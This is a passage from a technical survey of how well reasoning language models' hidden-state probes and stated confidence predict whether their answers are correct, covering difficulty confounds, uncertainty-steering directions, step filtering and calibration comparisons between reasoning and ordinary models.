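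| The same dataset | 0.82 (0.05) | 0.84 (0.03) | 0.80 (0.10) | 0.67 (0.07) |
| GSM8K | – | 0.80 (0.08) | 0.69 (0.25) | 0.56 (0.10) |
| MATH | 0.83 (0.04) | – | 0.76 (0.28) | 0.63 (0.08) |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 (0.17) | 0.74 (0.19) | 0.81 (0.31) | – |

Ranking carried over to new data better than calibration did. The probe trained on logic questions ranked AIME answers as well as the one trained on AIME, but its ECE was three times as high. (The AIME test has only 30 problems, so small differences in that column mean little.)

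Across all six models, the ECE on familiar data ranged from 0.01 to 0.14. But a weak probe can also have a low ECE. On KnowLogic, the Llama probe had a Brier score of 0.23, while always predicting the share of correct answers would have scored about 0.25.

Zhang and colleagues also probed an ordinary Llama-3.1-8B and got much worse results, which they take as a hint that training on long traces strengthens the signal. But the ordinary model's probe had far less training data, because that model gave one answer per problem while the reasoning model gave about six.

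*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) extends probing to larger models. Its linear probe had an AUROC of 0.95 for whole traces, compared with 0.82 for self-consistency and 0.67 for stated confidence. The paper reports a gap of 0.20 between detection from hidden states and from the text, which it describes as robust across nine models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters.

### Before the answer appears

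Zhang and colleagues also tested whether hidden states predict if an answer will be correct before the model has written it. They labeled each paragraph in a chunk by whether the answer at the end of the chunk was correct, and trained a probe on the Llama model's MATH traces. The probe's accuracy was about 65% a tenth of the way through the chunk and 69% at the midpoint, and it peaked at 79%. Most of the improvement came in the first and last tenths.

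Always predicting "right" would probably match the probe's accuracy at the midpoint of the chunk, because 77% of the answers in the training data were right. AUROC, which isn't affected by the share of right answers, also rose towards the end of the chunk, so there is some signal before the answer. But the traces contained about seven answers per problem. In every chunk after the first, the model had already written at least one answer, often presumably the same one it was about to give again. A cleaner test would use only the text before the first answer.

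### Stopping at a confident answer

If the probe's confidence in an intermediate answer is high enough, the system could stop there and save the remaining tokens. Zhang and colleagues tested this with the same Llama model on MATH. A confidence threshold of 0.85 used 24% fewer tokens than full traces and lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 88.2%. A threshold of 0.9 used 19% fewer tokens and kept accuracy at 88.6%. Stopping after a fixed number of answers gave about 82.5% accuracy, compared with 87.4% for the probe with the same number of tokens.

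They replayed the exit rule on finished traces instead of running it live. They also gave Gemini the correct answer when it extracted the intermediate ones, which could make the extraction cleaner than it would be in a deployed system. Other exit rules need no probe, so judging this one fairly requires comparing it with them.

### Correctness, difficulty or commitment?

A probe can score well without detecting any mistakes if the hidden states reflect only how difficult the problem is. They could also reflect how stable the model's answer is, which would help the probe because a model that keeps changing its answer is probably wrong more often.

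Comparing attempts at the same problem removes the effect of difficulty. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, writes the usual AUROC as a mixture:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}}=\lambda\,\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{within}}+(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the share of right–wrong pairs that come from the same problem. A score that depends only on the problem gives both attempts in such a pair the same value, so its within-problem AUROC is exactly 0.5. Its pooled AUROC can still be very high, because $\lambda$ is usually tiny. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026), which tests token certainty instead of hidden states, $\lambda$ averaged about 1%. One score in that paper had an AUROC of 0.583 within problems, 0.801 between problems, and 0.799 pooled.

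This matters most for claims about the first few tokens. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports an AUROC of 0.84 for a probe after only four tokens of reasoning. Bulut reconstructed a published result of this kind and got an AUROC of 0.849 when pooling all problems, but 0.496 among traces of the same problem. A measure of difficulty that used nothing from the trace reached 0.873 on 192,000 DeepSeek-R1 traces. *Hidden Error Awareness* reports an AUROC of 0.79 after the first reasoning step, before any error appears in the text, but this may well reflect problem difficulty too.

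Bulut also ran a new test on two small models, with the analysis fixed in advance. The difficulty rating, topic and wording of the problem predicted success with an AUROC of 0.83, and adding signals from the first 512 tokens raised this to 0.85. The interval for the gain ran from −0.05 to +0.17, so a moderate benefit remains possible. Bulut leaves open whether hidden states at intermediate answers, or in larger models, contain more information.

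The exit experiment doesn't show whether the probe detects that an intermediate answer is correct or only that the problem is easy. A probe that measured only difficulty would stop at the first answer on easy problems and never stop early on hard ones. This would also save tokens with little loss of accuracy, and it could do better than stopping after a fixed number of answers.

Sorting problems by difficulty is a weaker control. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) does this for three models on MATH. Its probe beat the model's own yes-or-no judgment of the answer at all five difficulty levels, by 0.02 to 0.19 AUROC, so the advantage at least isn't limited to easy problems.

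Hidden states still carry some signal about correctness when the comparison is between responses to the same question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studies models that pass each token through the same layers several times. The study cut responses off before they stated an answer and paired a right response with a wrong one to the same question. On 73 such pairs, its probe had an AUROC of 0.740 (interval 0.636 to 0.831).

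That signal may reflect whether the model has committed to an answer. In a second set of 237 pairs, the wrong response usually stated its final answer before the correct one did. The probe chose correctly in 76% of those pairs but in only 52% of the rest. A probe that tracked only timing should have done worse than chance on the rest, so timing probably explains only part of the signal, but there were just 52 such pairs.

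Simple text features are another useful baseline. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, probed Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters on hard mathematics. Their probe had an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. A classifier using eleven text features, such as how often the model backtracks and where the answer appears, reached 0.78 and 0.77. The hidden states added information, but most of what the probe could predict was already visible in the trace.

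### Which failures a probe misses

A wrong answer can come about in different ways, and Subhnil and colleagues separated them by sampling continuations from many points along each trace. If $q_t$ is the prefix success probability after step $t$, the best chance still ahead on that trace is

$$V_t^*=\max_{t'\ge t}q_{t'}$$

If $V_t^*$ is at or below 0.1 from the start, the problem is probably too hard for the model. If it drops to that level partway through, one step has ruined the trace. If it never drops that low, the trace is a near miss, and another attempt from almost any point in it might have worked. In the greatest common divisor example, writing 157 for 147 is the ruinous step if almost no continuation recovers from it.

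For the 8-billion-parameter model, the probe gave 81% of the ruined traces and 47% of the near misses at least a 50% chance of being right, so it was worse at flagging the ruined ones. This would make sense if the probe partly measures how settled the model is, since a ruined trace can proceed smoothly to its wrong answer. The probe was still well calibrated overall because wrong traces were a minority.

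A second probe, trained on the success rates of continuations, ranked the two kinds of failure in the opposite order. The two probes' training differed in several ways, so the labels may not be the only cause of the reversal. Whatever the cause, the first probe's blind spot isn't a fixed property of the hidden states.

Finding the step that ruins a trace proved harder. These steps tend to come late, at a median of 70% to 75% of the way through, so a simple rule is to always pick the step at a fixed fraction of the trace's length. In a model with 4 billion parameters, a probe trained to find the step did not beat this rule in any of ten runs. Averaging five such probes beat it under one of two training set-ups. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the only probe tested did worse than the rule.

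This result is tentative for two reasons. For about half the traces, the hidden state meant to represent the last step came from an earlier step. The target was also noisy because it was estimated from 4 to 16 continuations per point. Other designs may do better. Subhnil and colleagues cite Ni and colleagues (2026), who use a probe to estimate whether individual steps are correct.

### Directions built from words of doubt

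Every probe so far needs marked answers. Braun and colleagues avoid them with the U-Lens, which measures whether a hidden state points toward words of doubt or words of certainty. It works as follows:

1. Take published lists of 61 words of uncertainty and 348 of certainty. A separate language model sorts them into four categories: ambiguity, incompleteness, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty.
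2. For each word, find the direction in a middle layer that makes the model more inclined to produce that word. This uses the average Jacobian, a matrix that estimates how a small change in the middle layer affects the last one.
3. In each category, subtract the average certainty direction from the average uncertainty direction. Adjust the four results so that they are at right angles, and call them $u_1,\dots,u_4$.
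4. At the marker that ends the thinking, measure how far the hidden state $h$ points along each direction, and scale the four numbers so that their squares add up to 1. Call the results $\hat\alpha_c$.
5. Combine them into one reading, and multiply it by the mean token entropy $\bar H$ of the trace:

$$A=\sqrt{\sum_{c=1}^{4}\ln^2\!\bigl(1+e^{2\hat\alpha_c}\bigr)},\qquad S=A\,\bar H$$

A higher $S$ means more uncertainty. If the hidden state leans equally toward doubt in all four categories, every $\hat\alpha_c$ is 0.5 and $A$ is 2.63. If it leans equally toward certainty, every $\hat\alpha_c$ is −0.5 and $A$ is 0.63. With a mean entropy of 0.2 nats, $S$ is 0.53 in the first case and 0.13 in the second. The scaling in step 4 discards the strength of the lean, so weak and strong doubt can give the same $A$.

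Braun and colleagues tested this on the three models and four benchmarks from their length comparison. Among answers of similar length, the U-Lens had AUROCs of 0.684 for Gemma 4, 0.710 for Qwen3.5 and 0.683 for Magistral, higher than every baseline in the main comparison. Mean entropy alone had 0.661, 0.689 and 0.626, so the hidden-state reading adds about 0.02 for Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 and about 0.06 for Magistral.

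It also does more than detect words of doubt in the text. Its AUROC was 0.686 on the 77% of Gemma 4's traces that contained none of the listed uncertainty words.

That main comparison included only one method that learns from marked answers. A separate test covers trained probes, each fitted with 512 marked answers from one benchmark. "Mean difference" is a simple probe that uses the direction from the average right answer to the average wrong one. These AUROCs are not matched for length:

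| Method | Gemma 4 | Qwen3.5 | Magistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang-style probe, same benchmark | 0.818 | 0.794 | 0.774 |
| Zhang-style probe, other benchmarks | 0.597 | 0.634 | 0.660 |
| Mean difference, same benchmark | 0.773 | 0.722 | 0.700 |
| Mean difference, other benchmarks | 0.731 | 0.687 | 0.686 |
| U-Lens, no marked answers | 0.732 | 0.743 | 0.657 |

With a few hundred marked answers from the right task, training a probe is the better choice. Without them, on two of the three models the U-Lens does better than a Zhang-style probe trained on another task, and on Magistral the two are about equal. The mean difference transfers much better than the more flexible probe and beats the U-Lens on Magistral, but it falls behind the U-Lens on all three models when the answers have similar lengths.

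The poor transfer on Gemma 4 is partly due to one failed probe, which was trained on trivia questions. Its AUROC was exactly 0.500 on every other benchmark, which suggests it gave all the answers on those benchmarks the same score. Without it, the average would be about 0.63 instead of 0.597.

### Making a model hesitate

Prediction alone can't show whether the model uses these directions. Braun and colleagues therefore pushed Qwen3.5's hidden states along one direction at a time, in proportion to the size of the state:

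$$\tilde h=h+\lambda\,\lVert h\rVert\,u_c$$

They applied this in layers 32 to 54 of 64, either while the model processed the question or during 50 tokens of its thinking. In their examples, the model's output became hesitant and less confident, even on simple questions.

So the directions affect what the model writes, but it's less clear that they represent its uncertainty about the answer. They are derived from words that express doubt, so pushing along them should make such words more likely even if they don't represent that uncertainty. The evidence is also limited to examples from a single model, with no measured effect on accuracy.

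*Hidden Error Awareness* tried to repair wrong traces by inserting hidden states from correct ones. The output became incoherent and accuracy fell to zero. The paper concludes that the signal is diagnostic and not causal, but an intervention this disruptive can't really distinguish between the two. A gentler intervention might have had a different result.

### Removing steps before detection

Long traces also contain a lot of text that is of little use to a detector. In *Reasoning Denoiser*, Fang, Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues (2026) labeled 4,355 steps that Qwen3-8B wrote on AIME problems. They judged 27% of the steps informative, 24% irrelevant and 49% repetitive.

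The filter is trained using attention, the weight that the model gives to each earlier token when it processes the current one. The method labels steps as informative if they get a lot of attention from the last token of the answer, and as noise if they get little. A small network then learns to map informative steps close together and scatter the rest. On a new trace, the system discards the most isolated steps, typically 70% of all steps, and passes the rest to an ordinary detector.

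The filter raised the AUROC of a probe trained on marked answers by 0.04 to 0.09 across two 8-billion-parameter models and four benchmarks. On mathematics with Qwen3-8B, the AUROC rose from 0.811 to 0.871. An unsupervised probe gained more, between 0.11 and 0.24, though from a lower starting point. The filter also works on larger models, and a trained probe that used it reached 0.909 on factual questions for Qwen3-32B. Filtering the whole test set of factual questions took 49 seconds, while semantic entropy took 1,141 seconds.

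The attention-based training is probably not essential. Fang and colleagues compared six other ways of choosing steps on the factual questions. Two of them also improved all four detectors, and with the trained probe, one did slightly better than the new filter (0.873 against 0.864). Removing steps at random made every detector worse, so the choice of steps matters. The test sets were small, with about 140 problems in mathematics. The study also doesn't compare right and wrong attempts at the same problem, so part of the improvement could come from a clearer signal of how hard the problem is.

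### Compared with trained step scorers

| | Process reward model | Correctness probe | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Text of the trace | Hidden states | Hidden states and token probabilities |
| Labels | Correctness of steps, or success of continuations | Correctness of answers | None |
| Size | Usually billions of parameters | Often a few thousand | Four directions |
| Use with another model | Possible, though scores need recalibrating | Needs a new probe | Needs new directions |

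Probes take much less compute to train and run. A linear probe for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 4,097 parameters, and the model already computes the probe's input while writing the trace. Labels are also easy to get, because one trace supplies several intermediate answers and nobody has to sample continuations. The U-Lens adds less than a millisecond per answer, after a one-time calculation that needs only about 100 unlabeled prompts.

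Unlike a probe, a PRM doesn't need the weights of the model that wrote the trace. It also scores every step, while the evidence that probes can locate a bad step is weak. Both can lose calibration on harder problems, as happened on AIME with the Llama probe and with the PRM that Park and colleagues tested. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Subhnil and colleagues ran a probe and a PRM on the same traces, so it isn't known which ranks traces better.

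## Do models that reason state their confidence better than models that do not?

Probes need a model's weights, but anyone can ask a model how sure it is. The model generates a reply such as "90%" as ordinary text, based on the question, the trace and the answer, so the number need not match how often such answers are right.

### Ways of asking

The simplest way to get a model's confidence is to ask for a percentage, or a probability between 0 and 1, next to the answer. Researchers can also offer a list of labeled levels and convert the model's choice into a number. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses ten levels, from "Almost no chance" (0–0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9–1.0). A third option is to ask for several guesses, each with its own confidence, and keep the one with the highest. For the greatest common divisor question, the guesses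 might be 21 at 90%, 3 at 6%, 7 at 3% and 1 at 1%.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) also tests a method called P(True). The researcher shows the model an answer, asks whether it is correct, and uses the probability of the token "true" as the confidence. This confidence comes from a token probability, so it isn't strictly a stated confidence.

What a model's stated confidence means depends on when the model is asked for it. *CALIBER* (2026) asks both before and after the reasoning trace. Before the trace, the model can only estimate whether it can solve the question, while afterwards its stated confidence is about a particular answer.

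The format in which a model states its confidence can affect calibration as much as the choice of model. On TriviaQA, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1 traces had an ECE of 0.042 with the ten labeled levels and 0.184 with a bare number. Asking four ordinary models for four guesses on the same questions slightly worsened their ECE, though it improved AUROC for three of them.

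### The comparison by Yoon and colleagues

Yoon and colleagues compared six reasoning models with ordinary models built on the same base, all with about 32 billion parameters. They used 1,000 questions from each of six sets: two factual sets, TriviaQA and NonambigQA, and the mathematical and non-mathematical parts of two hard multiple-choice tests, SuperGPQA and MMLU-Pro. The same prompt asked every model to solve the question, assess its confidence and choose a confidence level. Three of the reasoning models rarely assessed their confidence, so the researchers inserted a sentence into their traces to start that step.

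These are the results on TriviaQA:

| Reasoning model | ECE, ordinary counterpart | ECE, reasoning | AUROC, ordinary counterpart | AUROC, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Qwen | 0.129 | 0.042 | 0.769 | 0.782 |
| OR1-Preview | 0.129 | 0.052 | 0.769 | 0.795 |
| QwQ | 0.129 | 0.063 | 0.769 | 0.807 |
| GLM-Z1 | 0.084 | 0.029 | 0.675 | 0.777 |
| EXAONE-Deep | 0.130 | 0.104 | 0.749 | 0.763 |
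| Qwen3, thinking on | 0.207 | 0.063 | 0.650 | 0.807 |

By the paper's count, the reasoning model was better on every measure in 33 of 36 settings. The full tables show a fourth exception on MMLU-Pro mathematics, where the R1-distilled Qwen had a slightly worse ECE than the non-reasoning model (0.105 against 0.094). The reasoning model had a better Brier score in all 36 settings.

The Qwen3 result is the most interesting because thinking can be switched on and off with the same weights, but the Qwen3 row is identical to the QwQ row to the third decimal in every main table, which looks like a copying error. In two further tests on TriviaQA, which have separate figures for Qwen3, thinking lowered its ECE from 0.169 to 0.079 when it answered with a label alone, and from 0.238 to 0.169 when it answered with a bare number. Thinking therefore probably does improve Qwen3's calibration, though the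 0.063 figure may be wrong.

Some of the improvement elsewhere comes from higher accuracy. If a model's stated confidence is always 90%, raising its accuracy from 50% to 60% cuts its ECE from 0.4 to 0.3. On SuperGPQA mathematics, the R1-distilled Qwen was 10.7 points more accurate than its counterpart, and its ECE was lower by 0.115, nearly the same amount. TriviaQA is better evidence that reasoning improves the stated confidence itself, because ECE fell by 0.087 there even though accuracy differed by less than one point.

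The ordinary Qwen2.5 model put more than 80% of its TriviaQA answers in the top two confidence levels. The R1-distilled version used a wider range but rarely stated a confidence below 55%. This hardly affects its calibration on TriviaQA, where it answered 73% of questions correctly, but on NonambigQA it answered 49% correctly and its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.195.

When models gave their confidence as a bare number instead of a label, most of the reasoning models' calibration advantage disappeared on NonambigQA. Three of the four reasoning models had a slightly or clearly worse ECE than their non-reasoning counterparts. Across the two factual sets, the four models still had a higher AUROC in all eight comparisons, by 0.05 to 0.15. In this format, reasoning therefore seems to help fairly reliably in ranking correct answers above incorrect ones, but how well stated confidence matches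 accuracy depends on how the models are asked for it.

### The multiple-choice exceptions

In the paper's three exceptions, all on multiple-choice questions, the ordinary model had the higher AUROC. For example, on SuperGPQA mathematics, GLM-4 had an AUROC of 0.681 and its reasoning counterpart 0.633, although the reasoning model had the better Brier score.

Yoon and colleagues traced this to the answer options. An ordinary model tends to give 95% confidence if the result it calculated is on the list. If it isn't, the model picks the nearest option and gives 85%. For example, if the model calculates a greatest common divisor of 1 but the options are 3, 7, 21 and 147, something went wrong, and the model's confidence is slightly lower as a result. That difference is enough for a good AUROC, even though 85% is far too high for an answer chosen this way.

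They call this an unearned advantage and attribute it partly to the use of only two levels. That explanation is doubtful, because merging levels that were in the right order can't raise AUROC, since a tie counts only half. The advantage comes from the cue in the options, which is real information about correctness but won't be there when the same model answers an open-ended question.

### Does the thinking itself cause the improvement?

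Yoon and colleagues ran three follow-up experiments. In the first, they cut each trace at eleven points, from 0% to 100% of its length, and had the model state an answer and a confidence at each point. They used the two factual datasets, where accuracy stays fairly stable if the trace ends early. For reasoning models, calibration improved steadily along the trace on nearly every measure. For ordinary models, it showed no clear trend or got worse.

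In one of their traces, the question is which Athenian reformer set up the council of 500. The answer is Cleisthenes wherever the trace is cut, but the confidence rises after a supporting fact appears, drops when Pericles comes up as a candidate, and recovers once he is ruled out. Scalena and colleagues found sudden jumps in answer probabilities, but the average over many questions can still rise smoothly if each trace jumps at a different point.

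In the second experiment, GPT-4.1 edited the R1-distilled Qwen's traces, and the model then gave its answer and confidence after the edited version:

| Trace | TriviaQA ECE | TriviaQA AUROC | NonambigQA ECE | NonambigQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| Without the assessment of confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
| Without words of doubt or certainty | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
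| Without exploration and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| No trace | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

(For the first edit, the researchers simply cut the trace before the confidence assessment. The next two also leave that assessment out.)

Removing exploration and backtracking hurt calibration the most, returning it to about the level with no trace at all. Yoon and colleagues conclude that considering alternatives makes the confidence accurate. But the edited trace keeps only the text that supports the final answer, and anyone who read such a one-sided argument would become too sure of its conclusion. The edited trace is also much shorter, so removing an equal amount of text at random would be a useful control. The experiment does show that the stated confidence depends heavily on what the trace contains.

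In the third row, the model without phrases like "I think" and "maybe" became more overconfident but better at separating right answers from wrong ones. These phrases seem to lower the model's stated confidence generally, which helps an overconfident model, without making that confidence a better guide to which answers are wrong.

In the third experiment, the prompt for three non-reasoning models included three examples of slow thinking from the R1-distilled Qwen. ECE, Brier score and AUROC improved for all three models on both factual datasets. GLM-4 improved the most, with its ECE on TriviaQA falling from 0.150 to 0.029 and its AUROC rising from 0.631 to 0.796. A model therefore doesn't need reasoning training to benefit from slow thinking. But the baseline prompt had no examples, so some of the gain may come from seeing worked examples of any kind.

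*Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found only minor differences between ordinary and reasoning models on short factual questions, including TriviaQA. It suggests that such questions need too little reasoning to reveal a difference, but that explanation is hard to reconcile with the gains above.

### Mathematics improves, factual recall often does not

Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Out Loud*, separated two ways of making a reasoning model. They compared ordinary models with models fine-tuned on another model's traces, and with models that had reinforcement learning on top of that. Each model gave a percentage with its answer. These are the ECEs for the 32-billion-parameter models and for two much larger DeepSeek models:

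| Benchmark | Ordinary Qwen2.5 | Fine-tuned on traces | Plus reinforcement learning | DeepSeek-V3 (ordinary) | DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 0.752 | 0.240 | 0.183 | 0.570 | 0.136 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.411 | 0.217 | 0.174 | 0.354 | 0.082 |
| SuperGPQA | 0.446 | 0.352 | 0.298 | 0.427 | 0.160 |
| LiveBench reasoning | 0.472 | 0.152 | 0.074 | 0.389 | 0.081 |
| SimpleQA (facts) | 0.623 | 0.702 | 0.624 | 0.515 | 0.324 |
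| FreshQA (facts) | 0.438 | 0.483 | 0.442 | 0.356 | 0.299 |

Higher accuracy alone could explain the whole drop in ECE on AIME, so the drop is weak evidence that the fine-tuned model states its confidence better. The ordinary model solved 9.7% of the problems, so its ECE of 0.752 means that its average confidence was at most 85%. The fine-tuned model solved 65.7%. If its average confidence had still been 85%, the gap between confidence and accuracy would have been 0.19, which is less than the ECE of 0.240 that Zeng and colleagues measured.

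Reinforcement learning seems to have helped more. The third model solved fewer problems (51.3%) than the second but had a lower ECE, so its average stated confidence must have been lower, at most 70%. Ranking also improved at each stage, with AUROC rising from 0.695 to 0.813 to 0.928.

On the two factual sets, fine-tuning on traces made calibration worse, and reinforcement learning only restored it to its original level. Only the large DeepSeek model improved. The smaller models' AUROC on SimpleQA hardly changed, staying between 0.611 and 0.615 at 32 billion parameters.

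The reasoning models also declined to answer far fewer questions. On the two factual sets, the ordinary 32-billion-parameter model declined 2,492 questions, the fine-tuned one 76, and the one with reinforcement learning 63. For DeepSeek, the count fell from 480 to 81. When the fine-tuned model answered questions that the ordinary one had declined, it got 3.7% right while stating roughly 75% confidence.

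The ECEs in the table leave out declined questions, which gave the ordinary model an easier set. So Zeng and colleagues repeated the comparison on questions that all the models of a given size had attempted. The fine-tuned models were still worse calibrated, with an ECE of 0.640 at 32 billion parameters against 0.591 for the ordinary model. Reasoning models don't always have worse calibration, however. Zeng and colleagues cite an OpenAI comparison in which the reasoning model o1 was better calibrated on factual questions than GPT-4o and declined more often.

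Both studies tested the ordinary Qwen2.5-32B and its R1-distilled counterpart on factual questions, and got opposite results. Differences in question difficulty probably explain much of the disagreement. The distilled model is right 73% of the time on TriviaQA and 7% on SimpleQA, so if it rarely gives a confidence below 55%, it will appear well calibrated on the first and badly overconfident on the second. The answer format may also matter. Zeng and colleagues asked for only a number, and doing so in the other study removed most of the distilled model's advantage.

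Asking for the confidence in a second turn had mixed effects on calibration. It cut the ordinary Qwen model's ECE on AIME from 0.752 to 0.289, but raised DeepSeek-R1's on SimpleQA from 0.324 to 0.551.

### Confidence in being right, or readiness to commit?

If stated confidence is an estimate of correctness, it is often a poor one. Kumaran tested whether it tracks something else, in three steps:

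1. The model answers a question.
2. In a separate prompt, it sees its answer and rates how likely it is to be correct.
3. In another prompt, it sees the answer again and either commits to showing it to a user or abstains.

Reasoning models also saw their trace in the last two steps. Nothing in the first two mentioned the later choice. The main measure is how much better the rating predicts the choice than it predicts correctness:

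$$\Delta=\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{choice}}-\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

For four ordinary models on two benchmarks, $\Delta$ ranged from 0.05 to 0.26 when the model picked from labeled levels. It was near zero or negative in seven of eight cases for the rescaled probability of the answer token. For four reasoning models (Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-235B) on four benchmarks, $\Delta$ for stated confidence was positive in 15 of 16 cases, with a median of 0.16. Within the noise, this is no smaller than for the ordinary models. A more neutral prompt for the choice, tested on the ordinary models, gave a similar pattern.

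A positive $\Delta$ doesn't prove much by itself, as Kumaran points out. For example, a perfectly calibrated model might rate half its answers 0.9 and half 0.6, and commit only to those rated above 0.75. Its ratings would predict its choices perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but their AUROC for correctness would be only 0.70, because many answers rated 0.6 are right and some rated 0.9 are wrong. $\Delta$ would then be 0.30 even though the model is perfectly calibrated.

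To rule this account out, Kumaran removed the part of the rating $c$ that a straight line can predict from the token probability $\ell$, which is the better guide to correctness in ordinary models:

$$r=c-(\hat a+\hat b\,\ell)$$

The remainder $r$ predicted the choice with a median AUROC of 0.64 and correctness with 0.49. Kumaran argues that it would be noise and predict neither if the rating were only a noisy estimate of correctness. Removing the rating from the token probability instead left a remainder that predicted both (0.63 for the choice and 0.69 for correctness). Kumaran concludes that stated confidence contains a component tied to commitment and unrelated to truth.

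These data cannot distinguish readiness to commit from a mistaken belief that the answer is right. If the model abstains when its rating is low, which is the account the argument is meant to rule out, then any noise in the rating also affects the choice. For example, if the model rates an answer 0.9 when 0.6 would be right, it will also commit to that answer. Such errors predict the choice but carry no information about correctness, and the same was true of the remainder. The analysis does rule out that the rating predicts the choice because it contains evidence of correctness missing from the token probability. It also rules out that the rating's errors are independent of the choice. Kumaran partly grants the limitation, writing that the claim is not that stated confidence is something other than confidence.

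The analysis is even weaker for reasoning models, because the token probability after a trace holds little information about correctness, so subtracting it removes little. To reduce this problem, Kumaran measured the token probability 95% of the way through the trace on two benchmarks, but stated confidence still predicted correctness better in four of the seven cases where both measures were available.

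### Steering the choice in Gemma 4

Kumaran also trained probes on the hidden states of Gemma 4 31B, with thinking off, at the token right after its answer. One probe predicted the later choice with an AUROC of 0.94, although the model had not yet seen the prompt offering that choice. Another predicted whether the answer was correct, with an AUROC of 0.66. The two probes' directions were almost at right angles. The difference in AUROC isn't surprising, because the same network makes the later choice, while correctness depends on facts that the network may not contain.

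The steering experiment tests cause and effect. It takes the average hidden state for the 100 answers with the highest stated confidence, and subtracts the average for the 100 with the lowest. Call this difference $v$, and let $w$ be the same difference for token probability. The part of $v$ that has nothing in common with $w$ is

$$v_\perp=v-\frac{v\cdot w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

Pushing the hidden states toward low confidence along $v_\perp$, just before the model chose whether to answer, made it abstain more often. Pushing the other way had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model normally abstained on only about 15% of questions. So something specific to stated confidence influences the choice rather than only correlating with it. However, pushing along the corresponding part of $w$ also changed the choice, and the experiment covers only one model, which wasn't reasoning.

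Asking a model how sure it is and then whether it stands by its answer therefore does not give a user two independent checks. The model's hidden states may be more informative than either reply. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports that on factual questions, a linear probe on the hidden states at the end of a reasoning model's trace was well calibrated, while the model's stated confidence was too high. In one example, the model stated a confidence of 90 for a wrong answer.

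### Doubt in the trace itself

Readers of a trace also judge a model's confidence from its wording. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* tests whether that wording matches the model's internal confidence, which is a separate question from whether the answer is right. For each step $s$, Gemini 2.5 Flash rates how decisive the wording is, $D(s)$, from 0 to 1. An internal confidence $C(s)$ comes from the model, and the faithfulness of the step is

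$$F(s)=1-|D(s)-C(s)|$$

The paper measures $C$ in three ways. The first is the running average of token probabilities from Mao and Venkat, described earlier. The second is DeepConf's token confidence, divided by 8 and capped at 1. For the third, the model writes ten continuations from just before the step, and $C$ is the share that agree with that step. The paper then computes a score for each dataset by averaging faithfulness over the range of confidence the model uses.

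An 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 averaged 0.66 to 0.78 over five benchmarks, depending on the measure of $C$, and QwQ-32B averaged 0.67 to 0.76. These scores are hard to interpret. If $C$ is spread evenly between 0.6 and 1, a model that always sounds 0.8 decisive scores 0.9, even though its decisiveness never varies with $C$. The scores also depend on the divisor of 8, which the researchers chose by looking at typical values.

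Across whole traces, decisiveness had a rank correlation of 0.63 with token confidence but only 0.10 with agreement between continuations. How sure a trace sounds therefore barely predicts whether the model would take the same steps again.

To isolate the effect of reasoning training, the paper compares two ordinary models with versions fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1 traces. On SuperGPQA, with $C$ from the running average:

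| Model | Decisiveness | Internal confidence | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Fine-tuned on traces | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Fine-tuned on traces | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.64 |

After fine-tuning, the models sound much more hesitant, but their internal confidence is as high as before. Measured by token confidence instead, Qwen's confidence fell somewhat, from 0.91 to 0.82, but its decisiveness fell far more. We would expect this if the models had learned hesitation as a style from the traces they imitated.

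Another explanation is that token probabilities measure how predictable the text is, even when the text expresses doubt. "Wait, maybe I should double-check that" can be a highly predictable sentence in a reasoning trace. It would then get a high $C$ and a low $D$, and count as unfaithful, even if the model was about to change its answer. The agreement measure has a similar weakness, because agreement is also high when all ten continuations express doubt.

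Prompts that ask for more faithful wording have helped ordinary models in earlier work, but here they raised accuracy and left average faithfulness scores about the same. Post-training made more difference than the prompt. Qwen3-8B, which hedges a lot even when its token confidence is high, scored 0.55 and 0.59 on two benchmarks, while the DeepSeek-R1 distillation of the same base model scored about 0.79 on both. The distilled model sounded more confident and had lower token confidence, so its wording matched its token confidence more closely. Readers therefore can't assume that "maybe" signals the same level of confidence in different models.

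## Does thinking longer sharpen or degrade confidence?

Giving a reasoning model a larger thinking budget differs from switching its reasoning on, because the model writes a trace with either the smaller or the larger budget. Many commercial models accept an effort setting or a token budget and determine how to use it. With open models, researchers can force the length of the trace. They cut it off at a chosen number of tokens, and if the model ends it earlier, they replace the end marker with the word "Wait".

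Comparing long and short traces at one setting doesn't measure this effect, because the long ones tend to come from harder questions.

### The first few hundred tokens

In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) varied the reasoning budget of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1 traces. They used 270 open-ended questions, 125 from mathematics sets and most of the rest testing factual recall. After each trace, the model gave an answer and its confidence as a percentage. For comparison, the researchers sampled ten answers without a trace and computed their semantic entropy. Together, the ten answers used about as many tokens as one 220-token trace.

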